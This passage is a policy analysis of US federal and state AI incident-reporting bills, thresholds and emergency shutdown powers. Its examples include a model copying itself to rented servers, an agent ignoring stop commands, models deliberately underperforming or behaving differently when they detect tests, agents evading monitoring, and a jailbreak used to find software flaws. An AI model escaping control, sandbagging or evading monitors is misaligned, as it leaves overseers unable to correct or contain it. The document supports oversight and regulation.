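California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces its full text. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois enacted SB 315 this summer, and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* summarizes its reporting rules.

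| Text | Developers who must report | Deadline, and what starts it | Recipient | Loss-of-control events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June draft of the FRONTIER Act | Trained a model with more than 10^26 operations; revenue above $50 million a year | 15 days from discovery | Director of CAISI | "Loss of control," undefined |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Trained, or began training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | 72 hours from facts that support a reasonable belief | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | "Loss of control," undefined; some deception of the developer |
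| AI Kill Switch Act | Offer a system that took over $100 million of computing to develop; earn at least $500 million a year from it | 15 days from awareness | Homeland Security Secretary | Pursuit of an unintended goal, interference with shutdown, concealment from monitors; none of it in structured testing |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | Commerce Department to decide within 180 days | 7 days from knowledge or reasonable belief | Commerce Secretary | Attempts to evade oversight, deceive operators or resist shutdown; some near misses |
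| California SB 53 | Trained, or began training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Loss of control that causes death or bodily injury; some deception of the developer |
| New York RAISE Act | Same models as California | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Some deception of the developer; other items largely follow California |
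| Illinois SB 315 | Modeled on California | 72 hours from facts that support a reasonable belief | State emergency agency and attorney general | Loss of control that causes death or bodily injury; some deception of the developer |

### Which developers each threshold misses

An "operation" here is one piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, done while training a model. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40 percent of its top speed does roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Training a model with 10^26 operations would take about 70 million chip-hours, or about $140 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. The operations test and the Kill Switch Act's $100 million computing test therefore set similar thresholds for now. The thresholds will diverge as computing gets cheaper, because $100 million will buy more operations each year.

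In the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the duty to report incidents depends only on the 10^26 test. The two spending tiers decide who has heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework or hiring an outside assessor, so the compute and spending tests exempt different kinds of developers.

- **10^26 operations.** This misses anyone who reaches dangerous capabilities with less computing, for instance by training a small model on a large one's outputs. It probably also misses a company that downloads somebody else's frontier model and retrains it lightly, because the definition of a frontier developer looks to the computing that developer used.
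- **$1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue, over three years.** A laboratory that lives on investors' money and sells nothing never becomes a "large frontier developer," however much it spends. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, announced at the start that it would release no product before superintelligence itself.
- **$10 billion in AI spending and more than $5 billion in revenue, over three years.** Only a handful of companies can qualify as "very large." A developer that spent $9 billion on frontier models would not need an outside assessor.
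- **$100 million of computing and $500 million in revenue.** The House's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) counts only revenue from the AI system itself. A company that gives its models away and earns its money from advertising might fall short. The company must also offer the system through an interface or hosted service, so one that only publishes models for download may escape as well.

The Kill Switch Act's test also leaves doubt about the Friday case, where copies of an unreleased model turn up on rented servers. The developer probably qualifies because of its other products. But the duty concerns technology the developer operates and makes available to others, and its lawyers could argue that the duty doesn't cover an unreleased model, which is not on sale and earns no revenue.

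According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), New York's RAISE Act originally combined tests of 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost, but the final version adopted California's coverage criteria.

All of these numbers will become outdated, and the bills differ in who may change them. The Homeland Security Secretary would have to update the Kill Switch Act's tests every year and could raise or lower them. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise its thresholds but not lower them. It would also require the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency, which is odd, because better algorithms are a reason to lower a computing threshold. If they cut the computing needed for a given ability by two thirds a year, then after two years a developer could match a model trained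 with 10^26 operations using about 10^25. That developer would not have to report, and changing that would take a new law.

A one-way rule, which lets the agency raise the compute threshold but not lower it, protects small companies from an agency that keeps widening its reach. That protection has some value, and Congress could still lower the threshold itself, but it has so far taken years over AI bills. Congress could instead let the agency lower the threshold to a fixed floor, say 10^25 operations, and small companies would still know how far the requirements could extend.

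H.R. 9477 avoids the problem by leaving coverage to the Commerce Department, which could set capability thresholds instead of size tests. The department would have to give particular weight to whether a model can do the things the bill makes reportable. Its rules could also reach companies that retrain other people's models. Capability is the right thing to measure, but a company might have to test its model thoroughly before it could know whether the law applied, whereas it could apply a computing test before training starts.

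### What counts as losing control

The FRONTIER Act lists "loss of control" as a critical safety incident but does not define it. The closest it comes is in its section on catastrophic risk, which includes a model "evading control" of its developer or user among the possible causes. The bill expressly directs the Under Secretary to write criteria for other vague terms, such as a "substantial modification" of a model, but not for this one. The Under Secretary could still publish guidance, and a court might find that the bill implies the power to write a rule. Until then, each company's lawyers would decide what counts as loss of control.

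The Friday case is easy to classify under any reading. A harder case is an agent that ignores a stop command for ten minutes, finishes its task and then shuts down. A cautious developer would report it, while a reluctant one would call it a bug. If the definition depended on whether the people in charge could reliably stop the system, both developers would at least have to answer the same question.

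The AI Kill Switch Act has a definition. A "loss-of-control scenario" is one in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. The bill gives four examples:

- disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure or another high-stakes setting;
- altering its safety restrictions without permission;
- subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- gaining unauthorized access to its own weights, the numbers that make up the model.

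The examples are good, but the general phrase is nearly as loose as the Hawley-Blumenthal definition, because a sales chatbot that learns to flatter customers for better ratings is arguably pursuing an unintended goal.

The bill then excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing." It defines red-teaming as adversarial testing in a controlled environment but doesn't define "other structured testing." Developers learn a lot from tests about whether they can control their models, and a test can go wrong in ways that affect outsiders. July's break-in at Hugging Face came out of an internal test, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether it happened during structured testing. The bill should make clear whether such incidents are excluded.

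H.R. 9477 has a better rule for behavior seen in tests. It exempts behavior from reporting only if an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior was the only cause, the model was not in production, and the behavior does not suggest that the model would act similarly in deployment. A developer must therefore report a test result suggesting that the model would deceive its operators in ordinary use.

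H.R. 9477 would require a developer to report behavior indicating that a model is trying to evade oversight, deceive evaluators, get around safeguards or resist shutdown, even if the attempt fails. The bill also covers near misses, where serious harm was likely and only luck prevented it. For example, if a model sent a copy of itself to an outside server that happened to be offline, the developer would have to report it because its safeguards did nothing to prevent the harm. The office would probably learn more from these reports than from any others, because they arrive before the damage. But it could receive too many of them. Coding agents often try another route when a safeguard blocks a command, and a literal reader could count each attempt as getting around a safeguard. Commerce would have to set a sensible minimum for reporting in its rules.

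California's SB 53 requires developers to report loss of control only when it causes "death or bodily injury," although the legislature named loss of control among the dangers that justified the law. The same condition applies to stolen or leaked model weights. The law firm Greenberg Traurig lists an identical loss-of-control requirement for Illinois. New York probably has it too, since its legislature replaced much of its own text with California's.

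In the Friday case nobody has been hurt, so the developer owes California no report under that heading. It might owe one under another, which covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. But the deception must also show "materially increased catastrophic risk," and the developer is the first to judge whether it does. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable chance that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. New York uses the same definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

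The injury condition's one advantage is that nobody has to argue about whether it applies. But if developers report only after an injury, the government learns of a loss of control after the best time to contain it. California's clause on loss of control is therefore nearly useless for Deviations that might become Bounded events.

### How long a duty can wait for its definitions

Congress has already tried leaving the definitions in a reporting law to an agency. In March 2022, after a run of attacks on pipelines and other essential services, it passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). Companies would have to tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) about a serious hack within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had happened, and about a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. Congress left CISA to decide by rule which companies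 and hacks the law covered, and gave it two years to propose the rule and another 18 months to finish it.

CISA published its proposal in April 2024 and estimated that it would cover more than 300,000 organizations. Industry groups, and some members of Congress who had worked on the law, objected that this was far too many. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule and moved its target to May 2026. In February 2026 it announced another round of meetings with industry about the rule's scope. By then, almost four years after the law passed, hospitals and power companies still did not have to report anything under it.

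H.R. 9477 has the same structure. Commerce would have 180 days to decide which developers and models the law covers, and no developer would owe a report until it did. The delay would probably be shorter than CISA's, since Commerce would be dealing with perhaps a dozen or two developers instead of 300,000 organizations. Still, six months is optimistic for a rule that has to define dangerous capabilities, and an administration that disliked the law could let the deadline pass.

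The Kill Switch Act has its own coverage tests and definitions, but the Homeland Security Secretary must create the reporting duty by rule within 90 days. The FRONTIER Act depends least on rulemaking. Its 72-hour reporting duty can operate once the Under Secretary has set up a way to receive reports, which the bill requires within 180 days. A sensible compromise would put a rough definition and size test in the law, effective from the start, and let the agency refine both later.

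### When the clock starts

Suppose the developer in the Friday case finds the copies at 8 p.m. Under the FRONTIER Act, its report would be due by 8 p.m. on Monday, when the copies will have been running for a week. H.R. 9477 would give it until the following Friday. The Kill Switch Act would give it 15 days, until 19 days after the copies first ran. SB 53 also sets a 15-day deadline, if its deception clause applies at all.

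When the reporting clock starts can matter as much as how many days it runs. In California's law and the June draft of the FRONTIER Act, it starts when a developer discovers an incident. A company could spend a week on an internal inquiry and say that it discovered the incident at the end. The introduced bill starts the clock when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. If an engineer had noticed the copies' traffic on Wednesday and worked out what it probably was, the 72 hours might run out on Saturday. New York's law, as quoted in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, starts the clock at either a determination or a reasonable belief.

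However the deadline is worded, a company with poor monitoring will learn of fewer incidents and so have to report fewer. The FRONTIER Act and SB 53 partly make up for this by requiring large developers to submit a summary of the risks from their internal use of models every three months, or on another agreed schedule. A summary that never mentions monitoring would be a warning sign that the developer may be missing incidents.

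While an event is still going on, a two-paragraph notice right away is more useful to the government than a complete account two weeks later. The usual objection to a short deadline is that early reports are often wrong and take engineers away from the emergency, but the bills address this reasonably by letting developers update their reports. H.R. 9477 would have Commerce design its rules for developers who don't yet know all the facts, and developers would file supplements as they learn more. The FRONTIER Act allows amended reports.

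The FRONTIER Act and all three state laws also set a 24-hour deadline, but only for an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Copies of a model loose on rented servers may not meet that test. H.R. 9477 would require faster reports for any "imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm," which fits the Friday case much better, but Commerce would still have to set the deadline.

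The FRONTIER Act's emergency clause also has a drafting problem. The 24-hour report goes to a law enforcement agency, and the bill makes it an exception to the 72-hour report to the Under Secretary. Read literally, the bill might leave the Under Secretary without any report on the most dangerous incidents. Congress should require both reports.

### Where the report goes, and who may read it

Confidentiality makes developers more willing to be frank, but it can also keep a warning from the people who need it. The FRONTIER Act limits reports to "personnel with a specific need to know," which seems to mean government staff. In the Friday case, the people who most need to know work for the companies that own the servers, and the Under Secretary's lawyers might hesitate to let anyone call those companies.

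State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports, so a report might reach dozens of offices with very different security. The bill exempts outside assessors' reports from federal public-records requests but not incident reports, so developers would have to rely on the general exemptions for trade secrets and similar material to protect those. Congress and the president would get a yearly summary with the names removed, the first by January 1, 2028.

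H.R. 9477 solves more of these problems. It exempts reports from public-records laws and allows Commerce to share them with other agencies, including the intelligence services. It also bars any government from using a report to regulate the developer, as H.R. 9363 does for the information CAISI receives. But unlike H.R. 9363, it still lets agencies use a report to respond to, reduce or prevent a risk to national security or public safety. That exception should cover both a call to the server companies and a shutdown order, and Congress could copy it into H.R. 9363 almost word for word.

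Under Moran's bill, the Commerce Secretary would have 48 hours after receiving a report of an imminent or ongoing risk to inform ten members of Congress: the two party leaders in each chamber and six committee chairs. The committees' senior minority members are not on the list, so from January only two of the ten would be Republicans. Adding them would be easy and would make it harder for either party to sit on a report.

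The AI Kill Switch Act exempts reports from public-records requests and has no rules on sharing them. California's emergency office may pass reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes a similar power in New York. A federal office might therefore learn of an incident from either state, if officials there chose to forward the report.

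The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for incident reporting. It is unclear whether that would end SB 53's existing duty, because lawyers could disagree about what "new" means. Trahan's revision would override only the weaker state laws. On loss of control, the federal duty is stronger than California's or Illinois's because it does not depend on an injury, so the public would lose fairly little if the state rules were overridden. Developers would file one form instead of three or four.

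SB 53 already has a gentler way to avoid duplicate reports. California's emergency office may designate a federal reporting rule at least as strict as the state's, and developers that follow the federal rule then satisfy the state one. The state duty would still apply if a later administration stopped enforcing the federal rule.

### The penalty for silence

The FRONTIER Act allows fines of up to $1 million a day, so a developer that reports 30 days late could owe up to $30 million. The Kill Switch Act and H.R. 9477 allow up to $2 million a day, or $60 million for the same delay. California caps the fine at $1 million for the whole violation, and frontier developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less must still report but can't be fined if they don't. In New York, only the attorney general can enforce the RAISE Act, since private citizens have no right to sue, according to IRMI's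 *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

For a company with $500 million in revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of a year's sales. The daily fines are more serious, but even those would not deter the largest developers if they thought nobody would find out. The Kill Switch Act and H.R. 9477 would each give a secretary subpoena power. H.R. 9477 limits that power to records that show whether a developer complied with the reporting duty, which would help prove a cover-up but not find the missing copies. The FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary no subpoena power and relies instead on annual outside audits of large developers and lawsuits by the attorney general.

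A developer's own employees are the people most likely to know about a hidden incident. SB 53 bars retaliation against staff who handle safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation of the law to the authorities. The June draft of the FRONTIER Act had a section protecting AI whistleblowers, but Obernolte and Trahan left it out of the bill they introduced in July.

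## Deciding when a threshold has been crossed

When a developer submits a report, someone has to decide whether it describes an emergency. In a law with standby powers, the activation trigger sets the standard for that decision. Lawmakers can base the trigger on a measured capability, a proxy such as computing power, an incident that has already happened, or an official's finding that danger is imminent. The federal government has one working threshold for frontier models, which concerns hacking skill.

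### Four kinds of trigger

A capability trigger depends on a test in which evaluators give a model a set of tasks, such as copying itself out of a sealed network. The trigger fires if the model succeeds often enough. The developer usually runs the test, though a government laboratory could. This kind of trigger is attractive because it can give early warning. In the Friday case, a self-copying test might have given weeks of notice.

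A failed test shows only that the model failed under those conditions. The same model may succeed a month later if an engineer gives it better tools or lets it try fifty times instead of five. A developer that prefers a low score can get one without falsifying anything, by putting little effort into drawing out the model's best performance.

A proxy trigger uses something that tends to accompany danger but is easier to measure, usually the computing power spent on training. This measure has the same gaps in a trigger as in a coverage threshold. For example, it can miss a model made by retraining somebody else's with little computing power. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, calls computing power a screen rather than a definition of risk, and points out that developers can arrange their training to stay below the threshold.

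Computing power is also too broad to serve as an activation trigger. By mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. An alert for each of them would not help a secretary identify which one was out of control. Computing power is more useful for deciding which companies a law covers.

An incident trigger applies only after something has gone wrong, so it requires no prediction. Such a trigger could use the definition of an "SI control incident" that NIST, the NSA and CISA published on October 16, 2026, in ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while training and testing AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarizes the practices. An SI control incident occurs when agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls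 or security measures. The agencies also defined a near miss as an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

The Friday case easily fits the definition. Some smaller events might too, since the agencies' examples include unauthorized financial transactions, and only the word "significant" distinguishes a large fraudulent transfer from a chatbot's mistaken refund.

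The word "uninstructed" may cause more trouble. If an outsider hides commands in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies treat the agent's action as instructed, so it isn't primarily a control incident. That distinction is useful to researchers studying why agents misbehave, but much less so in an emergency law, because copies of a model on rented servers are just as hard to recall no matter who started them. A developer could also say, truthfully or not, that it suspects an outside attacker, and investigators might need weeks to rule that out. Congress could adopt the agencies' definition without requiring that the action be uninstructed.

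The developer is the first to decide whether an incident has happened, because it holds the logs. It can miss an incident completely if the agent has interfered with the monitoring. The agencies advise developers to keep agents away from logs, test their monitors by attacking them, and place "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches something outside its limits. An incident trigger also fires only after something has gone wrong. In the Friday case, it could not have fired until the copies had been running for four days.

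The last option is to let an official decide, as the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act do by relying on a secretary's finding. An official can weigh evidence that no test covers and can act on incomplete information, which is usually all there is in an emergency. But a finding can rest on bad evidence or politics, and an official who does not want to act can decline to make one.

### An official's finding without a standard

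The Commerce Department's June 2026 action against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 rested on a finding of this kind. Three days after the models' release, the department barred foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using them. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

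Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the government's letter gave no details of the national security concern. This shows what happens when an official acts without a standard agreed beforehand, but the concern was misuse, so the episode is limited evidence about loss of control itself.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to find software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code to exploit one. Anthropic then ran the same tasks on weaker models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several of them found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit.

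Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. It also said that CAISI's researchers had tested the safeguards and agreed that they were very strong. CAISI had stopped publishing its assessments that month, so outsiders have to rely on the company's account. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30 after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if circumstances changed.

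The government may have had information that justified the order, but no one outside could check, because there was no written account of how serious a bypass had to be. Anthropic made the same complaint and, with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, proposed a scale. It would score a bypass on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it makes possible, how much effort an attack still needs, and how easily someone could find the technique.

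A similar scale for loss of control could cover how many systems the model has reached, whether engineers can still find all its copies, what the copies can do, and whether they are spreading. An official could score all four within an hour of a developer's call. The scores would be rough, but a court or congressional committee could later compare them with the evidence.

### Executive Order 14409, the one working threshold

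On June 2, ten days before the Commerce order, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Within 60 days, Section 3 required the agencies to create a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, with a score above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". It also required them to create, by the same deadline, a voluntary framework for developers whose models might reach that score.

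The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and officials from the War Department. In practice the process starts with the developer, who can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

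An earlier draft reportedly asked for up to 90 days. Trump withdrew it on May 21 because he worried it would hold American companies back in competing with Chinese ones, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026).

Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. A developer can therefore decline to submit a model without penalty under the order. However, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that companies outside the framework may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners.

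The clause protects developers less than it seems to, because it limits only how officials may read that one section. It could not stop Commerce from using export controls ten days later, and it does not bind Congress.

The White House finished the framework by the beginning of August and has kept it confidential. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say which companies took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's Sam Altman volunteered that his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, and called the process "productive".

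De Mooy suggests that officials publish a list of the kinds of AI capability that lead to review. She notes that export-control rules have long stated publicly how strong encryption must be before the rules apply, while the government's assessment methods stayed secret. She would also clarify the review period. The order sets a maximum of 30 days, but nobody outside knows when the count starts or what happens when it ends. She wants the developer to be free to release at that point unless the government invokes a specific legal power.

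Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends the secrecy on the grounds that there isn't much of a method to hide yet, and that the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on new offensive and defensive hacking abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. This argument has some merit, and publishing the test questions would also let developers train their models on them. But De Mooy is asking for the categories, and a developer could do little to exploit the knowledge that the government tests for, say, automated discovery of software flaws.

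The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes other gaps in the framework. Major developers might decline to participate, officials might draw the criteria too narrowly, and 30 days might be too short to find the problems. The order also provided no new money for the work.

For loss of control, the threshold's main limitation is that it measures hacking skill, not whether a model stays under its operators' control. Hacking skill does help a model escape, as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face showed. But the NSA's benchmark would flag an excellent hacker even if it stops whenever its operators tell it to. It could easily miss a model with ordinary hacking skills that might use a password left in a file and copy itself to a rented server.

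The framework also counts its 30 days back from a planned release to trusted partners. If a developer keeps a model for internal use, as in the Friday case, no such release is planned, so the review may never begin.

Three days after the order, Trump signed a related memorandum, NSPM-11, that does mention control. It tells national security agencies to make sure the AI systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It covers AI that the government uses, so it wouldn't apply to a commercial developer's internal systems.

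### What developers and testers can measure

A test for loss of control would have to establish whether a model could escape its operators' control and whether it would do so. Researchers have made more progress on the first question, mostly through indirect measures.

One capability that thresholds cover is a model's ability to do AI research. It matters because a company whose models build their own successors may come to rely on work that its staff can no longer check. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal safety policy, sets two levels for this ability. A model reaches "High" when it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer would have in 2024. One way to reach "Critical" is to produce a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months.

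These are reasonable things to watch, but only OpenAI can measure them. An outsider would need the company's records of who did what and an estimate of how fast it would have moved without the model. The "Critical" measure also takes months to confirm, and the company would have been relying on the model throughout.

Anthropic's 2025 policy set a threshold at a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had reached it. Anthropic acknowledged in the model's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, that the model did so well on most of the automated tests that they no longer helped to rule this out. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its employees, none of whom thought that better tools could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for such a researcher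 within three months.

Asking a company's employees who use a model every day is a fair way to judge whether it has crossed a threshold, but their answers would make a poor legal trigger because they work for the company that would have to comply.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, publishes the best-known outside measure, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks, so the best models have reached the limit of what those tasks can reliably measure.

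Even below that limit, the estimates change. In March METR corrected a modelling assumption, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. If Congress had set a threshold at 16 hours, a model measured at 18 hours in February would have been over it, and a 20 percent correction would have put it under, at 14.4 hours. The model itself would not have changed, so lawyers could easily dispute whether it had crossed the threshold.

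A time horizon, which METR measures mostly on software tasks, also doesn't measure whether a model obeys its operators. A model that can work alone for two days may still stop as soon as someone asks.

Models can often tell when they are being tested, which complicates tests of whether they would resist control. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Joe Needham and colleagues, 2025) measured this by asking models to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts into tests and real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect sorting, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92. The models in the study are more than a year old, and today's are probably no worse at this.

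A model's ability to recognize a test is a problem only if it changes how the model behaves, and there is some evidence that it sometimes does. When Anthropic researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, they suppressed the internal activity linked to recognizing a test. Some kinds of misbehavior became more frequent, so the model's earlier good behavior was partly a response to the test.

A model may also fail a test on purpose. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Alexander Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research gave models an arithmetic test along with documents indicating that developers would remove the models' abilities if they scored well. Several models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored lower than they otherwise would have. The setup was artificial, and the researchers had placed the documents where the models would find them. The result still bears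 directly on capability triggers, since future models will probably have read about any threshold Congress writes into a public law.

A high score on a dangerous-capability test is fairly good evidence of danger, but a low score is weak evidence of safety. A rule triggered by high scores will miss some dangerous models, so regulators should not presume that a model that passes the test is safe.

### Is it too early for thresholds?

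Stix and colleagues leave capability thresholds out of their playbook, arguing that researchers don't yet understand well enough which capabilities and tendencies lead to loss of control. They would instead manage three things that surround the model. Deployment context is the system's job and the setting it works in. Affordances are its means of affecting the world, such as an internet connection. Permissions are what its operators authorize it to do with those means.

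Operators should give a system only the affordances and permissions its task requires, which is familiar advice from computer security. A developer could start doing this tomorrow without knowing how capable the model is. In the Friday case, the copies needed a route out of the developer's network and a way to obtain servers. Removing either would probably have prevented the escape.

This is a good argument against writing a precise capability score into a statute, but a weaker one against having any threshold. De Mooy accepts that any line will be imperfect and would use it as an administrative screen, backed by dangerous-capability evaluations, incident reports and authority to update the criteria. Crossing the line would lead to closer review, so the screen could still be useful despite a good many errors.

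A threshold for AI loss of control is comparable to the legal blood alcohol limit for drivers, which is 0.08 percent in most states. The limit works because officers can measure blood alcohol cheaply and it tracks the risk of crashing. It doesn't define impairment, and some drivers above it may drive well. But researchers had decades of crash data when legislators set the limit, whereas almost no data connect AI test scores to a real loss of control. For now, the comparison better supports a threshold that triggers an inspection than one that triggers a shutdown.

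Without a written threshold, an official with an emergency power still applies some standard, and the company learns what that standard is only when it receives the official's letter. Anthropic's experience in June seems inconsistent with the idea that leaving the threshold undefined is the cautious choice.

The playbook's approach suggests another trigger, based on access. Congress could require a developer to notify the responsible office before it gives any agent the ability to change its own monitoring, or to reach both its own weights and the open internet without a person's approval. The developer sets those permissions, so it can tell whether the trigger applies without running a test. An access trigger would miss agents that obtain passwords nobody meant to give them, so an incident trigger would have to cover those. But the access trigger would fire earlier than an incident trigger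 and would not depend on whether the model recognized a test.

### How often an alarm would be real

Even a fairly accurate trigger will often be wrong if real emergencies are rare. The following numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the true ones. Suppose that:

- in any given year there is a 2 percent chance that the government really needs to use an emergency power;
- the trigger catches 80 percent of the real cases;
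- it fires wrongly in 5 percent of the other years.

In 1,000 such years, there would be 20 real emergencies, and the trigger would catch 16 of them. It would also fire in 49 of the other 980 years, when there was no emergency. Of its 65 firings, 16 would be genuine, or about 25 percent. An official who hears the alarm should therefore think it is probably false, even though the trigger is right in the great majority of years.

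Fewer false alarms get through if a second check must also agree before anyone uses the power. If that check is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are independent, it confirms 80 percent of the 16 genuine alarms, or 12.8, and 5 percent of the 49 false ones, or about 2.5. About 84 percent of the alarms that pass both checks are then genuine.

The improvement also means that the government misses more real emergencies: about 7 of the 20 when it requires both triggers, compared with 4 when it requires only one. The table also shows two other arrangements.

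| Rule for firing | Real emergencies caught, out of 20 | False firings in 1,000 years | Share of firings that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trigger | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| Both checks must agree, with unrelated errors | 12.8 | 2.5 | 84% |
| Both must agree, but the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 12.8 | 24.5 | 34% |
| Either check is enough | 19.2 | 95.6 | 17% |

Nearly all of the gain depends on the checks having different errors. If officials at the NSA and CAISI read the same developer log, an error in it will mislead both. In the Friday case, a useful second check would use a different source, such as the server companies' own records of which machines are running and who is paying for them.

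Independence is a problem for the existing threshold too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations before the agencies decide. These centers take no money from AI developers and already have secure facilities. But they work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the NSA.

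The result also depends heavily on the assumed yearly chance of a real need. If that chance were 10 percent, a single trigger would be right about 64 percent of the time it fired. At half a percent, it would be right about 7 percent of the time. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is will therefore disagree about whether to trust the same alarm, and better tests will only partly resolve that disagreement.

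The assumed false-alarm rate may also be too low. The example gives the whole country a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each year. If each of a dozen frontier models had an independent 5 percent chance, there would be at least one false alarm in about 46 percent of years.

An alarm that is right 25 percent of the time is tolerable if it leads only to a phone call and an instruction to preserve logs. Shutting down a model that thousands of businesses use calls for a more reliable one. Congress could therefore let either check start an inquiry but require both before a secretary restricts a model. The bottom row of the table would then apply to the inquiry and the second row to the restriction.

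The second check takes time, and the copies would keep running while officials waited for it. A 24-hour deadline for the second reviewer would limit the delay. The secretary could preserve the evidence and warn the server companies on Friday night, then decide on a shutdown by Saturday evening.

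## Standby powers to restrict or shut down a model

A cabinet secretary who decides that a model is out of control needs legal authority to order that it be restricted or shut down. A standby power is a law that grants this authority in advance. It specifies the trigger, the official who decides, the permitted measures, a time limit, a way to appeal, and who reviews the official's use of the power. Some standby powers also expire on a set date. Congress has created similar powers before, and the one for the electricity grid is a close match because it also covers privately owned systems that a software attack could disrupt within hours.

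### How the grid power works

In December 2015 Congress authorized the Energy Secretary to issue orders in a "grid security emergency". The term covers a cyberattack, an electromagnetic pulse, a solar storm or a physical attack that seriously affects the reliability of critical parts of the grid, or the imminent danger of one.

The president must identify the emergency in writing before the Energy Secretary can order measures to protect or restore the grid. The secretary decides which measures are necessary and can order them without notice or a hearing. The power itself has no end date, but each order lasts at most 15 days, and the secretary can reissue it only if the president signs a new determination. The president must promptly notify Congress. Utilities can recover their costs from customers, and the department must, where practicable, give them temporary access to the classified information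 behind an order.

Congress gave the department 180 days to write procedures for using this power. The department published them in January 2018, about 19 months late. No president appears to have declared a grid security emergency, but utilities and federal officials practice for one in GridEx, an exercise the industry holds every two years.

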